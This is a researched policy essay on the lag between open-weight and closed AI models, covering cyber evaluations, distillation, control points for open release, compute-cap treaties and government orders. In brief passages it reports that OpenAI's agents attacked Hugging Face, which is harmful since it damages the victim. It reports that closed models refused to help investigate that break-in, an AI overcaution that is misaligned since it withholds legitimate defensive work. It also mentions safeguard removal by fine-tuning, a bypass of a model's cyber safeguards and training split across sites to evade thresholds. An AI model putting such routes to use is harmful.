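| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects together | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the same model was only 3.4 months behind on an Artificial Analysis index. The model scored 51, level with GPT-5.4, while the best closed model already scored 60. An open model can therefore be only a few months behind and still be much less capable, if the best closed models have just improved sharply.

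AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for open models from most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, a technology executive, told NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* that the lag had fallen from ten months to four and would soon vanish, but he compared the top of the old range with the bottom of the new one. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch, estimated that GLM-5.3, then the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research had estimated a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These estimates use methods too different to show a trend within 2026, but they give no sign that the lag is about to reach zero.

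### Kimi K3 and the models after it

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. The model can take in a million tokens at once, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Within hours of the launch, it topped the coding leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models, the first Chinese model to do so, according to NDTV. Raschka puts it 95 days behind the frontier when the weights came out.

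Kimi K3 was much weaker at cyberattacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model tries to build an attack using each flaw, and the most serious success is being able to run any code on the victim's machine. The strongest American models did this for 20 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did it for none.

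On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Averages can understate the threat, because an attacker who can easily retry needs to succeed only once. The assessment is preliminary, and its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based only on the Chrome benchmark.

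The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain the weak cyber results. That is plausible, since American companies block many hacking requests, and a lab that copies their models' answers would collect few examples of successful attacks. But nobody has published evidence that this is the cause.

Kimi K3.1 Pro cut open models' general lag to 64 days in November. It could be further behind in cybersecurity, because Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from its training. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Claude Fable 5.2 then led on Raschka's scale with 368 points, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 and Ergo with 323.

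Most people who download the largest models cannot run them. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists a set-up with at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* in Tom's Hardware. The lag is longer for someone with a single consumer graphics card. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one matched the frontier within a year.

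### From two years to a few months

OpenAI offered GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, as a closed service in June 2020. Meta built a model of the same size, OPT, in May 2022, but gave the full weights only to researchers who applied. Two months later, and two years after GPT-3, BigScience released the first public model of this size, BLOOM. BigScience was a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, and it trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. By then OpenAI was selling improved versions of GPT-3, so BLOOM had matched the original's size without catching up to the frontier.

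*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, more than a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023. On Raschka's index, the same Llama model was only 71 days behind. The lag had fallen a long way since GPT-3 on both measures, but the historical trend depends heavily on the choice of test.

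In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, the first really capable open model of this kind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding that customers pay Anthropic for. Their judgement of R1 is sweeping, but if it is even partly right, open models have recently gained more in usefulness than the measured lag suggests.

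### What closes the gap

When a leading laboratory publishes its methods, followers don't have to pay to repeat its failed experiments. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described how it trained the model, so other laboratories could build reasoning models without working out the method themselves. Even from a closed release, competitors learn that an ability is achievable and can stop spending money on approaches that don't lead to it.

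Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. In a mixture of experts, for example, only part of the network processes each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion weights but uses 22 billion for each token. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, and Alibaba trained the model on about 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If every weight had been active, the total would have been 5.1 × 10^25, almost eleven times as much. The true saving is smaller, since a network that used all its weights would perform somewhat better. Chinese laboratories pursue such designs partly because American restrictions limit their access to advanced chips, as Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* points out.

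Cheaper chips help more over years than over months. If a dollar buys 40% more computation each year, a developer's budget buys 12% more after four months and more than five times as much after five years.

Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, is the most disputed of these causes. It takes less computing power than reinforcement learning from scratch, in which a model may fail at a hard problem many times before it produces a solution it can learn from. In distillation, the stronger model provides those solutions. The method works best when the answers include the reasoning behind them, so companies that sell closed models often hide the full reasoning.

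In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the three had broken its terms of service and its ban on access from China, and that copied models might lack its safeguards.

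Defenders of distillation reply that it is a standard technique, which the American companies use to make small models from their own large ones. They also call the companies' objections hypocritical, since the companies trained on other people's writing without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The charge of hypocrisy has merit, but it does not excuse fake accounts, and it is irrelevant to how much the copying helped.

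The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of how much distillation contributed. If each of Moonshot's exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be 17 billion, or about 0.1% of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot first trained Kimi K2. DeepSeek's share would be much smaller. But later stages of training use far less data, so a small set of excellent solutions can make a large difference there. Distillation probably shortened the lag for some abilities, but it cannot account for most of what these models learned.

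### A catch-up calculation

Suppose a closed developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and an open developer can use only 2 × 10^25. The open developer must wait until better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same ability by a factor of 25. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, this takes log 25 ÷ log *g* years.

Estimates of *g* range from about 3 to about 60. The low figure comes from research on how much compute a network needs to predict text at a fixed level of accuracy. The higher figures come from comparing the scores of finished models, which also reflect better training data, later training stages and copying. The last column of the table shows the wait if the closed model had needed only 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.

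| Yearly efficiency gain | Wait for a 25-fold saving | Wait for a 3.3-fold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.8 years | 8 months |
| 16 times | 1.2 years | 5 months |
| 60 times | 0.8 years | 3.5 months |

In every case, the requirement takes longer to fall 25-fold than the measured lag. For a lag of four months, it would have to fall by that factor three times a year, or more than 15,000-fold annually. Nobody believes algorithms improve that fast, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

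The compute estimates are the first thing to doubt. Closed developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 as speculative. It estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and gives it an ECI score of 147.4. GPT-5 scored higher a month later with about an eighth of the compute. Alibaba's updated Qwen3-235B, released 16 days after Grok 4, scored 145.8, within the margin of error of Grok 4, with about a hundredth of the compute. Algorithms did not improve a hundredfold in 16 days, so either Grok 4 used far more compute than its score required, or the estimate or the index is badly off. If closed developers often waste compute, their rivals are much less far behind than the raw compute ratio suggests.

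The calculation also starts from too late a date, because a developer fixes most of its methods before a long training run and then spends time testing the model. If a closed model takes six months to go from a fixed design to release and an open one takes three, a lag of four months between releases means seven months between designs. Meanwhile, open developers work on the same problems without waiting for a closed release.

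The estimate of the lag may be too short, for the reasons that Epoch and CAISI give. If the eight-month lag estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro is closer to the truth than Epoch's four months, a 16-fold annual efficiency gain would account for a factor of about 6 in the 25-fold compute disadvantage. Distillation and overestimated compute could easily explain the remaining factor of 4. IFP's figures lead to a similar result. If 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, efficiency improves about 13-fold a year, and a 25-fold disadvantage takes 15 months to overcome. Subtracting the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation would leave between eight and nine months.

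This agreement is weaker than it looks because every number in it is uncertain and some of them overlap. The estimates of 16 and 60 times a year already include some of the benefit of distillation, so subtracting all of it would count that part twice. The measured lag is compatible with ordinary progress in algorithms plus some copying if the true lag is more than four months or the closed models used less compute than people think. Nobody outside the companies has the data to distinguish between these explanations.

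### What could widen the gap

The most direct way for closed developers to pull ahead is to increase their compute faster than everyone else. If their compute advantage grew from 25 times to 100 times, open developers would need another six months to catch up with efficiency improving 16-fold each year, or more than another year with it improving 3-fold. Developers of open models may also start selling access to their best models and stop publishing the weights, which would lengthen the lag even if their research kept pace.

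Companies can also slow followers through secrecy, by publishing fewer details, hiding their models' reasoning or restricting their best model to selected customers. Competitors cannot distil a model that only its developer's staff can use. Open models' lag behind released models might then hold steady or even shrink while their lag behind the best unreleased models grew.

Closed laboratories could also use their unreleased models to speed up their own research, which Amodei says has begun. Suppose open models are four months behind and improving at the same pace as closed ones. The closed laboratories then start to progress one and a half times as fast. After a year they have made 18 months of progress at the old pace and the open ones 12, so the gap in ability has grown from 4 months' worth of progress to 10. But the lag on the calendar has risen only to 6.7 months, because the closed laboratories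 now make 10 months' worth of progress in that time. Anyone who tracked only the lag would underestimate how far ahead the closed laboratories had moved.

Mozilla, by contrast, found that open models were catching up. It compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete and put open models 4.4 months behind. It estimated that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would take the lead in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, which is a reason for caution, but the more important problem with this projection is that copying helps less as the copier gets closer, and cannot by itself put anyone in front. To overtake, open developers would have to make more of the discoveries themselves, with less compute and often with AI research assistants several months behind those used inside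 the closed laboratories.

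## At which points could open release be blocked?

Blocking open release means choosing a control point, a stage between chip and user at which a rule could take effect. A model is trained on chips in a data centre. Its developer decides whether to publish the weights, a hosting site distributes them, and cloud companies, businesses and individuals run them. A rule would have to reach only a handful of parties at the start of this chain, but millions at the end. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A ban is fairly practical at the early stages, but many of the proposals in Washington concern the later ones.

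### Chips and data centres

A few countries control the equipment needed to make chips for frontier training. The United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value added in chip-making equipment, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chip-making equipment as well.

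A chip rule affects who can train a model, whether or not they release it. The American restrictions hold back closed Chinese models as much as open ones, and American companies can still publish whatever they train. The restrictions limit open release only because most of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese.

Smugglers also get chips past export controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a ring that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months, before the US Justice Department broke it up. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek said it used to train V3, the model R1 was built on.

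A commentary in Lawfare calls the chip controls a cautionary tale because China moved closer to the frontier during three years of tightening restrictions. But the controls should be judged against how close Chinese laboratories would have come with all the chips they wanted, and the 16 to 1 American advantage in compute suggests they would have come closer still. American Action Forum expects the controls to slow China without stopping it, as Western export controls did to the Soviet bloc. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, sees limited benefits even if the government runs the hardware controls efficiently. The controls also reduce American chip companies' sales and give Chinese developers more reason to switch to Huawei's chips, which are much harder for Washington to control.

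Chinese companies could also legally rent the chips they could not buy, from data centres in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule restricting this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence for chips if they know a data centre will use them to give a company based in China, or in one of about twenty other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

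The unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would perform 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, somewhat less than DeepSeek used for V3. A run as large as Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 would take the same chips more than 50 years.

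The rule also covers chips already installed in foreign data centres, and operators above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. It applies to computing that others use to train models for the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer, and it had pressed Congress for a law giving it the power to regulate such sales. The law firm WilmerHale notes this reversal in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and a court might conclude that the bureau needed the law first. The rule is also open to evasion. It adds together the capacity of linked data centres, but a company could rent 700 chips from each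 of several operators that don't know about one another.

If the rule works, open models will arrive later, but Chinese laboratories could still publish everything they train. By IFP's figures, a laboratory that lost half its compute would fall roughly three months further behind.

### The developer, before release

Until a developer uploads a model's weights, it holds the only copies, so a government has one company to deal with. The government can demand tests, require changes or forbid the release, and its order will work as long as nobody steals or leaks the weights.

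Developers already decide for themselves whether to release a model openly. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a version to perform malicious tasks, to see what an abuser could do with it. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI used its own standards with no outside oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Each new open model also raises the existing level of danger, which makes the comparison easier for the next model to pass.

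*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which a model's assessed risks determine how openly its developer may release it. The assessments would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and a university or small company might be unable to pay for them. Requiring assessments only above a threshold of training compute would exempt most universities and small companies.

A government can bind only the developers in its own territory, but nearly all the developers of the strongest open-weight models are in China or the United States, so those two governments acting together could stop most open frontier releases. China has proposed export controls that could apply to its models, although Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply rather than actually cutting it off.

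### How LLaMA got out

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan to a copy of the weights, which took up more than 200 gigabytes. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

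Meta sent copyright notices to sites that carried the weights or tools for downloading them, and some copies disappeared, but the torrent kept working. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. It rounded each weight to about four bits, which shrank the file from 13 gigabytes to about 4. In the same month, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training that model to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. They published their examples and code, and hobbyists repeated the work on the leaked weights. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to the public and permitted most commercial uses.

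Meta lost control of LLaMA because it gave copies to many people, any of whom could pass them on. Meta could have avoided this by letting researchers use the models only on its own servers, but that would have ruled out much of what they wanted to do. The leak spread so quickly partly because the models were small. If someone leaked Kimi K3 today, most people could not run the 2.8-terabyte file themselves, though a foreign cloud company could run it for them.

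### Hosting sites and cloud companies

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks the US government should ban open models that fail a safety assessment, and that it could enforce the ban through hosting sites and American clouds. Hugging Face, one such site, had more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, and Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026. MacCarthy also quotes a journalist who disagrees, Tony Peng. Peng expects weights to spread worldwide within minutes, so he thinks a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans.

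Both are right about some users. A determined criminal would find a torrent or a Chinese download site. Most people would not bother, and a company would not build a product on a file its lawyers had told it to delete. MacCarthy compares banned models to stolen credit cards and other goods on the dark web, which are still for sale but which most people don't come across.

A host can easily recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its digital fingerprint. Even slight retraining changes the fingerprint, so the host would have to examine thousands of variants and decide which still count as the banned model.

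Cloud companies are a better control point for the largest models. The 64 processors that Kimi K3 needs would cost around $2 million if each were priced like an H100, so most users rely on someone else's. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks run open models for customers, and that competition among them pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A ban on hosting would end that cheap service for lawful customers.

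A ban would miss customers who rent bare machines and load the weights themselves. To catch them, a cloud company would have to inspect its customers' files, including those of banks and hospitals that pay it to keep their data private. Customers could also move to a host abroad. MacCarthy considers this the main weakness of a ban and wants an agreement with China to address it. Gomes thinks that without a supervised alternative, a ban would push activity from places that authorities can partly audit to places where they can see almost nothing.

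### Businesses and private machines

A government can also target companies that use the models. Just Security lists proposals including emergency powers to restrict business with Chinese developers, a ban on Chinese models in government systems, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. These measures would probably work on large companies, which have auditors and a lot to lose, but they would work less well on those companies' employees. In a Gartner survey that Gomes cites, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees used prohibited AI tools, although these tools were public services rather than downloaded models.

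A ban could do serious harm to lawful businesses. According to the Atlantic Council, nearly half of the founders who answered a survey by the startup investor Y Combinator used open-weight models in their products. Y Combinator was lobbying against restrictions at the time, so the figure may not be typical. The Atlantic Council's JP Schnapper-Casteras, who also works for a venture capital firm with AI investments, asks whether a ban would cover a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a variant hosted in Europe. He adds that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the break-in because closed models refused to help.

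Governments have almost no way to stop people from running a model at home. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on ordinary computers, so no provider keeps a record. The UK's AI Security Institute, cited by Gomes, found that training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy answers that governments also ban guns and child abuse images, even though enforcement is imperfect. But models can be copied, unlike guns, and they have lawful uses that would lead millions of people to keep them, unlike child abuse images. A law against possessing a model could add to the sentence of someone caught for another crime, but finding the file before then would require searches that few democracies would accept.

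Gomes prefers to build controls into chips. A processor could keep a tamper-resistant record of what it runs, or refuse large jobs without authorisation, even when the weights are public. These controls would restrict only people who needed new hardware, because existing processors lack them. They would also give whoever issued the authorisations great power over everyone's computing.

Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The table shows how much effectiveness each control point loses when a model's weights are published.

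| Control point | What a rule can do before publication | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and data centres | Prevent a training run or make it smaller | Limit who can run or retrain the largest models |
| Developer | Keep the weights private, or require tests and changes | Stop the next version, while existing copies stay in use |
| Hosting sites | Refuse the upload | Delete known copies, but not torrents or foreign mirrors |
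| Cloud companies | Protect stored weights from thieves | Stop offering the model, though foreign hosts may continue |
| Businesses | Nothing, since they don't have the model | Deter open use of a named model, but miss many variants |
| Private machines | Nothing, for the same reason | Punish the few users whom the police happen to find |

### Papers and ideas

Ideas are harder to contain than weights, because a new training method may fit into a few pages and a researcher who understands it can take it to another job without copying a file. American export rules also generally exempt published research and basic research that scientists intend to publish.

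In 1979 the US government got a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. Within months a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case. An AI method would be harder to suppress, because it has many peaceful uses and researchers in several countries are often working on the same one.

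Yet companies choose to withhold such research, and they have become stricter. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff they could share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on strategic papers about generative AI and required more internal approvals. One of its researchers told the newspaper he could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now.

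OpenAI was already withholding the details of GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic said that year that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up the field. This secrecy would probably continue even if nobody worried about safety, because competition is reason enough for it.

Secrecy of this kind delays the spread of ideas, but they still leak. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and engineers often move between its laboratories. DeepSeek and Moonshot still publish detailed technical reports, so American secrecy has partly shifted public research to China. A government that wanted less publication could achieve more by encouraging companies to keep their own secrets than by prosecuting authors, but independent researchers would then find it harder to check the companies' claims.

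### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment protects free speech, and US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get the government's permission before they publish. Lawyers who argue about model weights start from two cases over encryption software, which the government treated as a controlled export in the 1990s.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, as arms dealers did, and he sued. In 1999 two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel ruled for him. They reasoned that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to exchange ideas. They found that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained this exchange because officials had wide discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not get a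 prompt review by a court. They emphasised that they did not regard all software as expressive. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials allowed him to export a printed chapter containing code but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate what code does if it has a strong enough interest. The court sent the case back to a lower court because the export rules had changed.

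Supporters of protecting weights as expression can say that a researcher who publishes them is communicating a scientific result, which others study to learn how the model works. The numbers need not be directly readable to qualify, because nobody can read a music file either, and a ban on sharing songs would plainly restrict expression.

Opponents can reply that Bernstein won because people write and read source code. Nobody writes weights, which come out of an automatic process, and most people download them to run the model. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order forbidding a magazine to post it, because the order was directed at what the program did. A court could apply the same reasoning to a model that helps people make weapons.

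No Supreme Court decision settles the question. A judge would probably find some expression in weights and then ask whether the danger justified the rule, so the outcome would depend on the evidence about the danger. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The faults that judges found in the licensing rules in Bernstein's case suggest that these protections might be narrow criteria, a short deadline for officials and a quick appeal to a court. American courts are most suspicious of rules that apply before publication, which is when a rule would work best.

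### A treaty to halt training

A government could avoid the speech question by preventing the training of the most powerful models. Andrea Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty that would limit training compute worldwide. The fullest design so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt AI progress, possibly for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes superintelligence built with anything like present methods would wipe out humanity.

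The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than that, and the largest recent runs used several hundred times that limit. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit the code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would face no controls.

To enforce the limits, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. That many chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Members would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and could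 respond to violations with sanctions or, if those failed, by disrupting the project.

The treaty would restrict research too, because a compute cap weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that training becomes 3 times as efficient each year. GPT-5 used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and at that rate a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could match it in just under four years. If training became 16 times as efficient each year, it would take about 18 months. The coalition would therefore ban research on more capable general AI, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. It would check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

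The treaty would prevent the release of stronger open models, since nobody could train them, but it would leave existing ones in use. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models exceeded the limit, many with public weights, and Scher and colleagues concede that it is not feasible to stop people from using them. They would ban only further training of these models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. This ban might prevent major improvements, but removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that much compute, so the treaty would do little about misuse of current models.

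Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is worried enough to sign, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. They answer the charge that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present race is worse, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. Their answer depends on superintelligence being near. Someone who thinks it is distant, or who puts the risk of extinction far below the 10% that Scher and colleagues use in their argument, has good reason to reject inspectors in laboratories and limits on research.

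The treaty proposal says the halt must come before AI can do much of the work of AI research, because afterwards the coalition would have to control the running of models as well as their training. Amodei says AI has already begun to speed up that work. If he is right, the treaty would need more intrusive inspections than proposed, and it could not control any open-weight models with this ability.

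### Could training escape over the internet?

Compute rules depend on large data centres being easy to find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two ways to spread training across sites. In distributed training, one organisation divides a run among several clusters that it owns or rents. In decentralised training, many independent contributors each provide some of the hardware. Either could keep every site below a reporting threshold.

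The difficulty in training a model across separate sites is communication. In ordinary training, the processors share their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 10 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 20 gigabytes, which would take almost three minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection, while the step itself may take seconds. Newer methods let each site train alone for perhaps 500 steps and then share only the total change. But each site usually needs to hold a full copy of the model, so the contributors tend to be small data centres rather than home computers. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes dividing the training into parts small enough for consumer machines.

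In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In March 2026 the Templar network reported one of the largest runs of this kind, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens and took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is eight times the compute of Prime Intellect's run, but about a thousandth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

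*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that within a decade, spread-out training could make frontier runs harder to detect. It also cites the sceptic Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that nobody could govern it without controlling computers in general.

How soon this matters depends on the compute cap. In 100 days at 40% of peak speed, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's treaty, would therefore need about 300 H100s, or 19 clusters of the size that could legally remain outside monitored facilities. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 146,000 H100s, or more than 9,000 such clusters, and slow connections would raise both numbers. A secret group could plausibly manage 19 clusters, but nobody could easily buy, power and conceal 9,000, which is why Kryś and colleagues still consider export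 controls useful. A cap far below the frontier is thus easier to evade than one close to it, and every improvement in training methods makes the smaller runs more valuable.

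## What have governments done about open weights?

By early December 2026, the United States, China and the European Union had all written rules for advanced AI models, and none had banned publishing weights. The most drastic action, an American order of June 2026, applied to two closed models. Most of the strongest open-weight developers are under Chinese jurisdiction. China has drafted controls that could stop them, but the draft includes an easy route for open releases.

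### American restraint from 2023 to 2025

President Biden asked for a study of open weights in an executive order of October 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, collected more than 300 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The agency judged open models by their marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. It considered restricting publication, leaving it alone, or monitoring the evidence while preparing to act. It chose the last option because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

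That was a reasonable judgement in 2024. The most capable open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was only a week old, and AI agents had not yet broken into companies on their own. NTIA wanted the government to keep testing open models, and CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are the kind of evidence it had in mind. It is harder to decide in advance which result would justify blocking a release.

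California came closer to restricting open weights. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to keep the ability to shut a model down. Publishers of open models objected that they could not switch off a downloaded file, and lawmakers limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. The publishers still feared liability for what other people did with altered versions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A milder law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, whether their models are open or closed, but they don't need permission to release a model.

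In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration added model weights to the list of controlled exports. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP or more to most of the world. The rule exempted published weights, because officials thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the open model instead.

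Under the second exemption, every strong open release would have freed some closed American models from control. If the rule had still been in force when Moonshot published Kimi K3, it would no longer have covered any weaker closed model, however much compute had gone into training it. The government had in effect accepted that it could not usefully control an ability once someone had released it openly. An article in Just Security argued for leaving open models out, on the grounds that people would get around the controls and the United States would lose influence. It recommended assessing the risk of each model and choosing a suitable form of release.

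The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It objected that the rule would burden American business and harm relations with other countries, but it did not object to the exemption for open weights. Its AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models because they could become worldwide standards, and left the decision to publish to each developer. The two administrations disagreed about much of AI export policy, so their agreement on open weights is good evidence that American reluctance to restrict them went beyond one party.

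### An order that switched off closed models

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of new models' cyber abilities during the 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing system, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department required licences for two models already on sale.

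On a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the US government telling it to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. A ban on foreigners would also be difficult for the laboratories, where up to 70% of the technical staff were born abroad, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

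Officials did not explain their security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that they had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for cyberattacks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. The legal basis was also doubtful. The order required a licence for exports, as Khawam explains, but a customer who sends questions to a hosted model never receives the weights. The Commerce Department took a similarly broad view of exports in November, when it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips.

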